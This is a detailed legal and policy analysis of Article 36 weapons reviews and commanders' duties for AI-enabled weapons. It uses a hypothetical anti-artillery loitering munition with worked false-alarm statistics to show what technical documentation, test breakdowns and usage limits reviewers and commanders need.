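Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. Repeating the review at intervals while the weapon is in service, as is commonly proposed, may not achieve this if the weapon is still learning. If reviews take place every three months, the munition could develop a dangerous behavior the day after one review and keep it until the next. To stay preventive, each review would have to cover everything the weapon might learn before the next one.

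Reviewing a weapon that learns is feasible only if its designers restrict what it can learn. A reviewer could probably assess a munition that may only improve its aim at moving vehicles. It would be much harder to approve one that may lower its own threshold for reporting artillery. If a hundred munitions learn separately, the reviewer soon has a hundred different weapons to assess.

Lawyers also disagree about how much change calls for a new review. The ICRC would require one whenever a change, including one from machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life. Buchan rejects continuous review and would require a new review only after a material change. Under that test, software that defends a state's networks needs another review if developers modify it to pursue attackers into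 their own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not.

The law on cyber weapons has a similar threshold. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, "significant changes" to a cyber weapon trigger a new review, but "minor changes" that don't alter its operational effects do not. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano propose using this threshold for AI, though they concede that the boundary is hard to draw in practice.

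Changes to a trained model are even harder to assess, because nobody can tell from the size of a change what it will do. If the developer retrains the munition's model with more pictures of snow, nearly every weight may shift slightly. The false-alarm rate in summer might stay at 1% or rise to 3%. Comparing the old and new files won't show which, so the developer has to run the tests again.

People can often tell whether a software update is "material" only after testing it. A state could set the permitted error rates in advance, test each new version against them, and send a version back for legal review if it fails or gains a new function. Testers can reuse recorded pictures, so repeating the tests costs far less than filming thousands of trucks again. They would need to add new pictures from time to time, or the developer might end up with a model that does well mainly on the familiar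 ones.

A weapon may need another review even if its software hasn't changed. The ICRC's guide calls for one when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects. If units report that the munition keeps diving at trucks carrying pipes, the reviewer should review it again. Buchan adds that a state must repeat the review when its legal obligations change, for example when it joins a new treaty.

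Legal reviewers may not have time to assess every update to a weapon that changes often. Goussac and Liivoja observe that armed forces acquire some AI systems more like services than products, which fits badly with a single review before purchase. Cyber forces have the same problem because they often build a tool for one operation and modify it repeatedly. Vestner and Borgesano say that a review by the military lawyers who advise the commander may be enough in such cases. They suggest Germany's practice of conducting cyber reviews alongside operational planning as a model for AI.

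The munition is only partly comparable to a cyber tool built for one network. The cyber tool has one expected use, which a lawyer close to the operation may know better than anyone at the ministry, whereas many units would use the munition in many places. A lawyer at headquarters can check whether tomorrow's mission falls within the conditions of the approval, but can't find out overnight whether new model weights have raised the false-alarm rate. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge, or access to the right experts, to review complex AI in the field.

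### Software that only proposes targets

Article 36 covers new "means" and "methods" of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan adopts a definition of means as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. This includes software that helps people find targets, but not software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate.

Buchan applies this to three Israeli decision-support systems, relying largely on press and human rights reports. Lavender marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. People make the final decision to attack in each case, but Buchan concludes that all three systems are means of warfare and need a review.

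The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A reviewer in a state with that policy must determine whether the software is an integral part of a weapon. Buchan considers Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system a single weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. An analyst who checks suspected gun positions on a headquarters computer interrupts that chain. The same trained model might therefore get a full review inside a munition and none at headquarters, although its errors could lead to the same mistaken strikes in either place.

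Goussac and Liivoja warn against relying on definitions to settle whether software needs a legal review. They recommend a functional approach in which the state lists what the software does, asks whether international law regulates any of those functions, and then checks whether the software allows people to comply. Software that a headquarters uses to verify targets would then need a review, because attackers have a legal duty to verify their targets.

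When software marks targets for analysts to check, the reviewer has to foresee how people will use it as well as how often it errs. Suppose it wrongly marks 1% of trucks as guns. If analysts catch nine out of ten of these mistakes, one truck in 1,000 gets through as a target. If they are in a hurry and catch only half, five in 1,000 do. The reviewer can't learn either rate by testing the software alone.

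A reviewer can identify some risks without figures or knowledge of the model. The Where's Daddy? system finds people at home, where their families and neighbours are likely to be. Buchan argues that a review should warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful assessment before each attack, and have them consider waiting until fewer civilians are nearby or using a less destructive munition. This advice would apply even if the software were fully transparent and never made a mistake.

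### How many states carry out reviews

All this matters only in countries that review new weapons. Fewer than 20 are known to do so, according to a 2019 count that Buchan still relies on in 2026. More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires these reviews. The only known reviewers outside the treaty are the United States and Israel. If the count includes them, at most 17 parties, or about one in ten, are known to conduct the required reviews.

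Older sources give much the same picture. The UK government (2016) reported that 14 states were the main participants in a 2015 forum on weapons reviews, and SIPRI (2017) knew of "only a very limited number of states" with a formal procedure. The true number may be higher, since states tend to conduct reviews in secret. There are some signs of progress. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* describes a positive trend in reviews of cyber weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that government experts presented their national practices in Geneva in March 2025, at the third meeting in a series that Australia began in 2023.

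States outside the treaty can stop reviewing weapons more easily than its parties can. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind every state. Buchan accepts that its customary status is doubtful but derives a narrower duty from the Geneva Conventions, whose first article requires states to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it. On this view, every state must review a weapon before fielding it, but not necessarily while studying or developing it.

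Minor (2016), in *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warned that national reviews of autonomous weapons could reach inconsistent results and approve unacceptable weapons. For many countries, the more immediate risk is that no review takes place. Under the ICRC's guide, a state that buys the munition abroad must conduct its own review and may not simply rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. A buyer with no review procedure may issue the munition to its troops before any of its lawyers has asked how often it mistakes a truck for a gun.

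## The technical documentation a legal review needs

A legal reviewer usually learns how often a weapon makes mistakes from the technical file, which contains the developer's documents on design, training data, tests, limits and changes. Article 36 doesn't specify what the file must contain, and countries' practices differ. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the practice of nine governments. Germany normally requires a complete technical description covering the weapon's intended use, actual effects and reliability, and the risks that remain when troops use it as intended. US policy generally doesn't specify the type of information required. The Dutch commission doesn't usually treat reliability as part of the legal review, because procurement staff already check it to protect the troops and the budget.

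The Dutch division of labour makes sense for a rifle that jams. It suits the loitering munition less well, because a false alarm is a reliability problem that may also lead to an attack on a civilian. The commission does consider concerns about a weapon's targeting, so the lawyers might still learn the false-alarm rate that way.

The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006) has a longer list of evidence, but it includes nothing on training data. The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive also called JSP 936, fills much of that gap. It applies to military AI in general, including personnel software, and legal reviews are only one of its subjects. The ministry accepts that explaining an individual decision may be impossible and writes that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of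 these systems."

The technical file grows as the weapon is developed. The ICRC recommends reviews at the concept stage, during the development and testing of prototypes, and before the state signs a production contract. For the munition, the first file might contain little more than an intended use, a list of targets and a test plan. The prototype stage adds training data and early results. By the last stage, the reviewer needs results from the camera and processor that the munition will carry. If the developer tested on other equipment, the Ministry of Defence requires an analysis of the differences.

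### Intended use and target classes

The reviewer learns from the statement of intended use which circumstances to assess, and from the list of target classes whether the weapon searches only for military objectives. "Anti-artillery munition" is too vague as a statement of intended use. A useful statement would be that the munition searches farmland for self-propelled artillery for up to 40 minutes, with the hours of use and the expected traffic included.

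The developer can't write this entry alone. Backstrom and Henderson's *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) emphasises that lawyers need to know how the forces will use a weapon before they can write meaningful guidelines for it.

The file should also list everything the model can report. Suppose its only classes are artillery, truck and empty ground. A tracked excavator with a long arm belongs to none of them, but the shares the model assigns to the three classes must still add up to one, and the largest may well go to artillery. A reviewer who sees the list can ask about excavators without knowing anything about weights or layers.

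### Training data and labels

The reviewer needs this part of the file to judge whether good test results are likely to hold where the army will use the weapon, even though no legal rule prohibits narrow training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. If all the munition's training pictures come from one summer in one country, the reviewer knows to ask for tests elsewhere.

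The Ministry of Defence wants data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance can mean showing the model rare objects more often than they occur in real life. Trucks with long pipes may be one in 200 on the road, but the developer might make them one in 20 in the training set so that the model learns to recognise them. Accuracy includes using pictures from the same kind of sensor that the weapon uses. Computer-generated pictures need extra checks, because a model can rely on features that a person wouldn't notice.

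Labelling errors are hard to spot from test results. If the people who label the training pictures mistake a truck for a gun, the model learns the mistake. If they also label the test pictures, the same mistake can count as a correct detection. A second team could label a sample independently, and the file could report how often the two teams disagreed. Tradewind AI's *SHIELD Development/Acquisition*, a checklist from a Pentagon toolkit, has programme staff plan to document who collected and labelled the data and how it was modified.

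### Test results by condition

Test results bear most directly on whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. The reviewer needs to know who ran the tests and on what material, because developers can unintentionally make a weak model look good. Backstrom and Henderson cite a 2008 report by US defence advisers, who found that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but proved unreliable with real data.

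To guard against this, the Ministry of Defence requires verification data for a separate team to use. Where possible, this data should be collected separately from the training data, and it should include cases inside, at the edge of and outside the intended conditions.

US guidance is more scattered. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a hypothetical targeting program through the Pentagon's rules for acquiring software. The core rules require a test strategy, but more specific expectations about AI, including how performance varies with operating conditions, come from supplementary guidance by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A manager who followed only the core rules might deliver a file that gives only an overall error rate.

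To see what a single rate can hide, suppose the developer has shown the munition 300 civilian trucks, and it has reported three of them as artillery. The summary page gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. Further on, the file breaks the results down by light:

| Light | Trucks shown | False alarms | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 250 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.5% |
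| Dusk | 50 | 3 | 6% | 1.3% to 16.5% |
| Both | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |

The 1% figure depends on the testers having shown the munition five times as many trucks by day as at dusk. If they had shown equal numbers and found the same day and dusk rates, the overall figure would have been 3%. An army that plans to search mostly at dusk should expect a rate closer to 6%.

On the busy road with four guns and 200 trucks, if the false-alarm rate is 1%, about a third of the munition's reports are of trucks. If the rate is 6%, the munition makes 12 false reports on average, and about three-quarters of its reports are of trucks.

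Three errors aren't many, so the reviewer should ask whether they all fell at dusk by chance. If light made no difference, any three of the 300 trucks would be equally likely to cause the errors. The probability that all three would be among the 50 at dusk is

(50 × 49 × 48) / (300 × 299 × 298) ≈ 0.0044

or about 1 in 230. This is strong evidence if the testers planned from the start to compare day with dusk. If someone tried 20 different breakdowns and picked the most striking, it is weaker, because the chance of at least one such coincidence in 20 independent comparisons is about 8%. The three errors might also come from one truck that drove past three times. The file should therefore say when the testers chose the categories, and how many different vehicles and evenings the 50 dusk trials cover.

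The reviewer can act on the table without knowing how the model works. If the limit for false alarms is 2%, only the daytime results are good enough. The dusk rate could still be below 2%, since the interval starts at 1.3%, but the developer has to show that the weapon stays within the limit. The reviewer could approve the munition for daylight only, with a rule that units can apply, such as ending every search an hour before sunset. Another option is to allow dusk missions only where the roads are closed to civilians.

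An explanation of the cause would help the reviewer decide where the restriction should begin and end. Perhaps the drivers had switched on their headlights, and the model mistakes a bright spot on a vehicle for a muzzle flash. Trucks with their headlights on in fog at noon would then be at risk too, and the daylight approval would be too broad. Perhaps the low sun casts long shadows that look like barrels, in which case early morning is as risky as evening. Or perhaps all the dusk pictures come from one muddy lane, and the time of day is irrelevant.

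An engineer could look for the cause with saliency maps of the three pictures. Testers could also film the same trucks at dusk with their headlights on and off, which might reveal the cause without anyone examining the model. Until somebody finds it, the reviewer has reason to be wary of fog, early mornings and other conditions that resemble dusk.

### Failure modes and behaviour outside the envelope

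Error rates show only how often a weapon fails, so the reviewer also needs a list of the ways it can fail to decide which conditions to attach to an approval. For the munition, the list might include trucks carrying pipes, a dirty lens, and a navigation error that moves the search area over a village. The last two don't involve the trained model, but a navigation error could endanger far more civilians than misidentifying a few trucks.

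The Ministry of Defence requires developers to analyse reasonable failure modes, prevent them by design where they can, and report the remaining risks to the "risk owner", the official who manages them. Somebody then has to make sure that the lawyers are also told about these risks.

The file should also explain what the weapon does outside its operating envelope, to help the reviewer judge whether the forces can still limit its effects. The British directive requires developers to demonstrate safe behaviour there too. For example, a munition approved only for daylight use could carry a light sensor that blocks attacks below a set brightness. A reviewer can understand that rule, and testers can check it quickly.

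Unfamiliar objects are harder, because an excavator in bright sunshine won't trip a light sensor, and the model may give it a high confidence score. The ministry concedes that developers are unlikely to identify every possible input outside the intended design. The most useful evidence would be a test with objects the model has never seen, showing how often the munition attacks them.

### The operator's screen and the abort command

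If the reviewer counts the operator as a safeguard, the file must include evidence that the operator can act as one. The legal question is whether people using the weapon can take feasible precautions, including cancelling an attack when the target turns out to be civilian.

Tests with real operators are more useful than pictures of the screen alone. Testers could mix recordings of the three misidentified trucks with recordings of real guns, and count how many of the mistaken attacks the operators call off. The Ministry of Defence requires an analysis of which tasks go to people and which to the machine, partly to provide evidence for legal reviews. Users must also take part in testing, including after developers retrain a system.

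The documentation also needs figures for any abort function. Backstrom and Henderson quote a description of Fire Shadow, a British loitering munition whose operator would be able to divert it or abort an attack and send it back to circling. That description leaves out the timing. Suppose the munition in the example dives for 12 seconds. The picture reaches the operator one second late, the abort command takes another second to arrive, and the munition can't pull out of the dive in the last three seconds. The operator then has seven seconds to recognise a truck and react.

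The file should also describe what happens when the radio link fails. If the army expects jamming, the reviewer should assess the weapon as though it had no abort command, at least for missions in jammed areas.

### The change log

A change log lists each version of the weapon's software, what the developer changed and why, and how the new version performed in tests. It helps the reviewer decide whether the weapon in service still matches the one that passed the review. Pump Court Chambers, a barristers' chambers that advises arms developers, recommends logs that show what each change affects and what it doesn't. That advice suits ordinary software, but after retraining a model, the developer can find out what has stayed the same only by testing.

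Suppose the developer retrains the munition's model with more dusk pictures and repeats the test on 300 trucks. The new version makes no errors at dusk but misidentifies three of the 250 daytime trucks as guns. The overall error rate is still 1%, so a log that recorded only this figure would show no change. But the upper end of the interval for daytime has risen from 1.5% to about 3.5%, and daytime is the only condition the reviewer approved. Engineers call the loss of an old ability during new training "catastrophic forgetting". The Ministry of Defence requires tests of existing as well as new behaviour after an update to catch it.

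The log should also name in advance the events that send the weapon back to the reviewer. For the munition, these could include

- an upper bound above the limit in any approved condition
- a new target class
- a new camera or processor
- a change to the abort function
- use in a new region or season
- repeated reports of the same mistake from units in the field.

A new region belongs on the list even if the software stays the same, because a new way of using a system can reopen the legal questions, as Pump Court Chambers points out. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Dutch commission can also make its approval conditional on a repeat review after a set period. This is useful for catching changes that nobody thought to list.

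### Lawyers who cannot read the file

According to Buchan, reviewers don't have to be technical experts, but they must understand the training process, the test results and the weapon's likely effects. Buchan cites a SIPRI report that expects a good grasp of computer science, robotics, biotechnology and neuroscience, a much higher standard that few lawyers could meet.

Training is one remedy. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* lists technical training for military lawyers among the best practices that the ICRC drew up with governments. A short course could teach a lawyer to read a confidence interval and ask for results by condition, but the lawyer probably still wouldn't be able to notice that all the dusk pictures come from one lane.

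Another remedy is to have experts work with the lawyers. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a Swedish review body that includes specialists in arms technology, medicine and military affairs, and can ask for more information if test results don't meet scientific criteria. In Britain, before the lawyers sign their written advice, the experts they consulted must confirm that it reports their information correctly. This should catch misunderstandings, but it is less likely to catch omissions. For example, an engineer could truthfully confirm a false-alarm rate of 1% even if the advice leaves out how the weapon performs at dusk.

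A standard form with a compulsory table of results by condition would help with that and take little effort, but somebody still has to choose the rows. If the form offers only "day" and "night", the developer can put the results for trucks at dusk in whichever row makes the weapon look better.

Even a well-trained reviewer may not know how much evidence is enough. The Ministry of Defence says that confidence in a system must match the reliance people place on it, but declines to provide a scale. It calls the directive an "aiming point" in many respects, because many supporting tools are still in development. In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Farrow (2026) lists the adequacy of evidence and argument among eight areas where the directive is difficult to apply.

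### Suppliers who withhold data

A supplier may refuse to hand over training data for good commercial reasons. The images are expensive to collect, a competitor could use them, and some may belong to another company. The supplier may also not have all the data, because many developers build on models and tools from elsewhere. In such cases the Ministry of Defence requires "compelling arguments" that the outside components haven't undermined confidence in the product.

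The state has the most influence before it signs the contract. The ICRC says buyers should get all relevant information from the seller before the purchase, and that reviewers should be able to order any tests they need. Tradewind AI lists terms that program staff should consider, including usage rights, access for auditing the model, and data in formats that don't tie the buyer to one company. The British directive recommends that those writing contracts consider access to data, algorithms and models, and settle who owns the tests. These are mostly recommendations, and a small army buying a popular weapon may not get the terms it wants.

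If the supplier still refuses, the state can run its own tests. It can drive 300 trucks past the camera at different times of day without having the model's weights, and the developer can't have trained the model on the new pictures. Such tests can replace the supplier's error rates, but they are a poor substitute for information about the training data. Without that information, the testers don't know which conditions the training data lacked, so they may spend their budget testing the model in rain when headlights are causing the errors.

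As a compromise, the supplier could let a few government engineers inspect the data at its premises and report to the lawyer, who would then have to rely on their summary. Secrecy inside the government can cause similar problems, since weapons programmes often restrict details to small groups. Backstrom and Henderson say lawyers, engineers and operators need to work together "imaginatively" to get around such limits, which suggests there is no standard procedure for doing so.

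### Weapons bought finished from abroad

A foreign weapon comes with evidence gathered for another army. If the seller tested the munition on dry plains and the buyer has snowy forests, even an honest and complete file may contain little evidence of how the munition will perform there. The buyer can keep the results that apply and test the remaining conditions, but with a 2% limit each new condition requires tests with at least another 149 trucks.

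States sometimes share the work of legal review. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Belgium may use other states' test results. The Dutch commission never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful, but it can accept a foreign government's assessment if that government is willing to substantiate it, or on the basis of earlier experience with that state. Relying on earlier experience is hard to reconcile with the duty to conduct one's own review, because a trusted ally may have reviewed a munition carefully but only for use over open desert, while the receiving state plans to use it elsewhere.

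Export rules may stop a willing seller from sharing everything. US reviews are classified because they contain secret and proprietary information, though the government can give some of it to a foreign buyer. The Ministry of Defence advises its staff to check whether foreign export controls on data, algorithms and models would prevent Britain from maintaining or modifying a system. Under such controls, a buyer could discover the dusk problem but be unable to fix it.

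As a last resort, the reviewer can limit approval to the conditions the file covers or refuse it. The effect depends on the country. The Dutch minister's decision on a review binds the armed forces, but the Belgian and Swedish review bodies can only give advice. In the United States, a weapon needs a legal review before the government can buy it, but the reviewing lawyer generally can't restrict its use alone. A lawyer who finds the three false alarms at dusk may therefore have to persuade someone else not to allow the munition to be launched in the evening.

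## What a commander needs in order to set limits on use

Once the munition reaches a unit, a commander has to decide whether to launch it over a particular area of farmland the next morning. The legal reviewer may already have ruled out evening searches because of the errors at dusk. Within the approved conditions, the commander can set five kinds of limit.

| Limit | Information it depends on |
|---|---|
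| Target type | What the model can report, how often it is wrong at the current threshold, and whether the enemy has such vehicles here |
| Area | How closely the terrain resembles the test sites, how many guns and civilian vehicles are inside, and how far the munition may drift off course |
| Duration | How traffic, light and weather will change, and how soon the intelligence will be out of date |
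| Number of engagements | How many guns are probably there, how many mistakes to expect, and whether mistakes tend to come in groups |
| Conditions for abort | What the operator can see, how long a command takes to arrive, and what the munition does if the link fails |

The developer can supply the error rates and the delay before an abort command takes effect. The numbers of guns and trucks have to come from drones, patrols and people who know the roads. Since each munition strikes only once, the commander sets the number of engagements by deciding how many to launch.

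### Choosing shells from a table

Commanders routinely choose conventional munitions without knowing the physics of a fuze. They or their staff look up how accurately a munition lands and how much damage it does to a given type of target. US planners, for example, use the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals.

A common measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius around the aim point within which half the rounds land. If the rounds scatter in a bell-shaped pattern, equally in all directions, the share landing within r metres of the aim point is

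1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

Suppose two hypothetical types of shell can each destroy a gun by landing within 20 metres of it. The first has a CEP of 10 metres, so about 94% of shells land close enough. The second has a CEP of 30 metres, so only about 27% do, and about 6% land more than 60 metres from the aim point. A commander who knows that a family lives 60 metres from the gun can choose between the two types on these figures alone.

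Such figures rest on well-understood physics. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that few of the tactical and operational models that go beyond physics have been adequately validated. Commanders still use some of them to structure decisions and challenge assumptions.

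A table of error rates can help a commander set limits on the munition's use, much as the accuracy table does for the shell. But a shell's error is a distance, so the commander can check what stands near the aim point. The munition errs by misidentifying a target, and the truck it strikes by mistake may be anywhere in the search area.

Commanders also have less experience to draw on with autonomous weapons. Jonathan Kwik, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute, makes this point in the Lieber Institute's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), a summary of Kwik's book of the same name. A reasonably experienced commander can tell when a rocket launcher would put civilians at undue risk, but could not work out from any amount of experience why a reflection from a stained-glass window makes an otherwise reliable autonomous weapon fail.

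### The same munition over two areas

The commander can extend the legal reviewer's comparison of a quiet and a busy road to any search area. Let G be the number of guns that come into view during a search and T the number of civilian trucks. The munition detects a share d of the guns and mistakes a share f of the trucks for guns. If each vehicle counts once, the commander should expect d × G correct alarms and f × T false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is about

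dG / (dG + fT)

With d at 95% and f at 1%, two possible search areas compare as follows:

| Area | Guns | Trucks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 5 | 500 | 4.75 | 5 | 49% |
| Quiet | 5 | 20 | 4.75 | 0.2 | 96% |

The munition is the same in both rows. The commander cuts the expected number of false alarms from five to 0.2 by moving the search from the busy area to the quiet one. That is a bigger improvement than most developers could achieve by retraining the model.

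The formula also implies that at least 90% of alarms will be right only if there are no more than about ten trucks for each gun. A staff officer can check that ratio from drone footage without knowing anything about neural networks.

The number of trucks depends on the length of the search as well as the area. If 20 trucks an hour drive through the quiet area, a four-hour search encounters 80 of them, and the share of correct alarms falls to about 86%.

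The result is just as sensitive to the number of guns, which the commander may know less well. If the guns left during the night, every alarm is false, and even with only 20 trucks on the road there is about an 18% chance of at least one. A similar problem arises if the commander launches ten munitions against five guns, because once the first few have destroyed the guns, the rest can find only trucks. This is a good reason to launch no more munitions than there are confirmed guns.

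A weapon can also cause a lot of harm even when most of its alarms are correct. With 50 guns and 500 trucks, about 90% of alarms are right, but the commander should still expect five false ones. Proportionality requires the commander to consider the expected harm to civilians, so the number of trucks matters as well as the percentage of correct alarms.

### What breaks the calculation

The error rates come from tests, and the munition may perform worse in conditions the testers did not cover. Probasco and colleagues call this a context shift. They give the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which may not work on towns in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Users can sometimes see that a system's performance has dropped, but not always.

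If the munition's false-alarm rate is really 6%, as in the dusk tests, the commander should expect 1.2 false alarms in the quiet area and 30 in the busy area. About 80% of all alarms would be correct in the quiet area, compared with only 14% in the busy area. Choosing a quiet area therefore also gives some protection if the commander's estimate of the error rate is wrong.

Mistakes may also occur together. If each of the 20 trucks has an independent 1% chance of being mistaken for artillery, the chance of two or more false alarms in a search is under 2%. If the trucks instead travel as a convoy of identical vehicles, and one convoy in 100 is of a type the model always mistakes for artillery, the average is still 0.2 false alarms per search. But one search in 100 now produces 20 false alarms, and the rest produce none.

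Launching several munitions doesn't guard against a mistaken identification, because they all carry the same fixed model. Copies of the model that are shown a truck from the same angle will probably make the same mistake, whereas several people looking at it may disagree. Only a limit on the number of munitions can keep that mistake from being repeated in 20 strikes.

An enemy can also deliberately make a sensor's confidence figures misleading. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the object is actually a set of cardboard wheel cut-outs made to deceive it. Attacking cardboard guns in an empty field would waste munitions, but if the enemy put them beside a farmhouse, the attack could kill a family.

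The enemy can make the alarms less reliable without deceiving the model. If the gun crews move from the quiet area to the busy one and the munitions follow, the share of correct alarms drops from 96% to 49%. The law requires defenders to avoid placing military objectives near civilians, but attackers must still meet their own duties if defenders don't comply.

### Changing the limits during operations

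The commander can compare the expected results with the actual ones. In the quiet area, about 4% of alarms should be false. If five of the first 20 turn out to be trucks, something has probably changed, because a true rate of 4% would produce that many only about once in 1,000 times. (This assumes independent mistakes, so five trucks from one convoy would be weaker evidence.) The commander should then suspend launches until somebody finds the cause. For this comparison, people must check what the munitions hit, which may be difficult behind enemy lines.

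CSET's advice is similar, although it concerns decision-support systems rather than weapons that fire by themselves. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a system, and be able to reverse that decision when conditions change. They also want units to be certified frequently or even continuously, with data scientists and test experts examining the system's performance.

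The US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a ship's gun for shooting down incoming missiles, is a precedent for limiting use. It can fire autonomously, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and according to a well-known protocol.

A commander using software that proposes targets also has to limit the pace of work. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET brief (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used one such system, Maven Smart System, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If each analyst now handles far more proposals, the commander needs to know how many a person can check properly in an hour. The brief warns that organisations may use the apparent ease of such tools as a reason to cut staff or hurry decisions.

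### What the law expects a commander to know

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duties of precaution and proportionality on those who plan or decide on an attack. They cannot carry out these duties without some information about the weapon. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* points out that the law already requires attackers to have information about the location, the target and the weapon's effects.

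Courts judge a commander's expectations against those of a "reasonable military commander", a standard that Devitt describes as at least aspiring to be objective. In the 2003 *Galić* case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. A commander who has a file that gives a 1% false-alarm rate and drone footage that shows 500 trucks has enough information to work out that about half the alarms will be wrong.

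Command responsibility is a separate doctrine about crimes committed by subordinates. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for the crimes of forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Additional Protocol I is somewhat narrower, covering commanders who knew of the crimes or had information that should have led them to conclude that subordinates were committing or would commit them. The Rome Statute can therefore more easily apply to a commander who never asked what subordinates were doing.

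The doctrine of command responsibility applies if an operator keeps launching munitions at traffic they know is civilian and the commander ignores the reports. It doesn't apply directly to a munition, because a machine cannot commit a crime.

If the commander personally orders the launch, a prosecutor generally has to prove intent or knowledge. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Kwik quotes a warning that this may be difficult with an autonomous weapon, because the people who programmed or deployed it may have lacked the necessary knowledge. So a commander who never read the weapon's error rates could be harder to convict than one who did, though the state remains responsible for an unlawful attack.

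In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. By analogy, a court could ask what the commander should have found out about the munition. That could fairly include the conditions of its approval, its error rates, the traffic in the area and any reports of earlier mistakes. It would be unreasonable to expect the commander to find out why one truck scored 0.90, since even the manufacturer may not know.

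### Kwik on lawful use

Kwik's book is about a commander who already has an autonomous weapon and must decide whether to use it. Kwik writes in the Lieber Institute summary that the commander has little influence over how reliable or understandable the weapon is, or how well it was legally reviewed. The state has to provide usable accuracy figures, training and a clear description of where the weapon works, which the commander must then apply to the situation they face.

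Kwik calls that description the Intended Operational Environment. Programmers, reviewers and commanders all work from it, and it might specify small towns and suburbs, regular enemy forces, daytime and no extreme weather. As long as commanders use the weapon within that environment, they can rely on the reviewer's legal assessment.

That assurance holds only if the description also covers traffic, because the busy and quiet areas could both be farmland in daytime and good weather. A usable description would need to set a maximum number of civilian vehicles, or a limit such as ten trucks per gun.

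Kwik doesn't think commanders have time to study explainable-AI tools or half a dozen accuracy measures while they plan an attack, so Kwik condenses the legal tests into three flowcharts. One follows Articles 51 and 57 of the Protocol, and some of its arrows lead to "REJECT USE". Another is for weighing the advantages of an AI weapon against the difficulty of using it lawfully, since an ordinary weapon may be the better choice.

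The 2022 article seems to ask for more. It draws on proposals published between 2013 and 2021 and makes awareness one of five elements of human control, along with weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. It lists not understanding how a system makes decisions as a failure of awareness. The later approach is more realistic for a field commander, who can learn that the munition fails at dusk much faster than they can learn how its layers work.

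A commander also needs to know how much activity one legal assessment may cover. According to the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*, Kwik groups strikes that are close together in time and space as one attack. Kwik rejects counting each activation as one attack, because a single assessment could then cover a great deal of autonomous activity, and also rejects counting each shot, because the weapon may then become unusable. On Kwik's view, five munitions searching the same fields within 40 minutes would probably be one attack, while a search of another valley that afternoon would need a new assessment.

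### From human control to human command

The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". It wanted the law to require such control over individual attacks, according to *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini). *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) derives the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, doesn't really have control.

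Some researchers want to replace control with command, so that a person sets the terms in advance and remains responsible for what follows. Devitt models this on advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they want in case they later become unable to choose. In an "advance control directive", a commander would specify what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene.

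Devitt suggests that the directive include a description of the system, the conditions it needs, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and what the system must record. For the munition, the directive might permit three launches against self-propelled artillery in a marked area between 10:00 and 10:40, and forbid any launch if more than 30 trucks are in the area.

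Commanders would prepare by working through simulated scenarios, with fast events slowed down and slow ones sped up. The officer who signs the directive would need to know the system in detail, including when it stops, and be able to reason well about probabilities. More senior commanders would need only a summary.

Devitt also takes from medicine the idea that consent is invalid if someone withheld important facts. A commander who has seen only an overall error rate of 1%, not the results at dusk, would be in much the same position as a badly informed patient.

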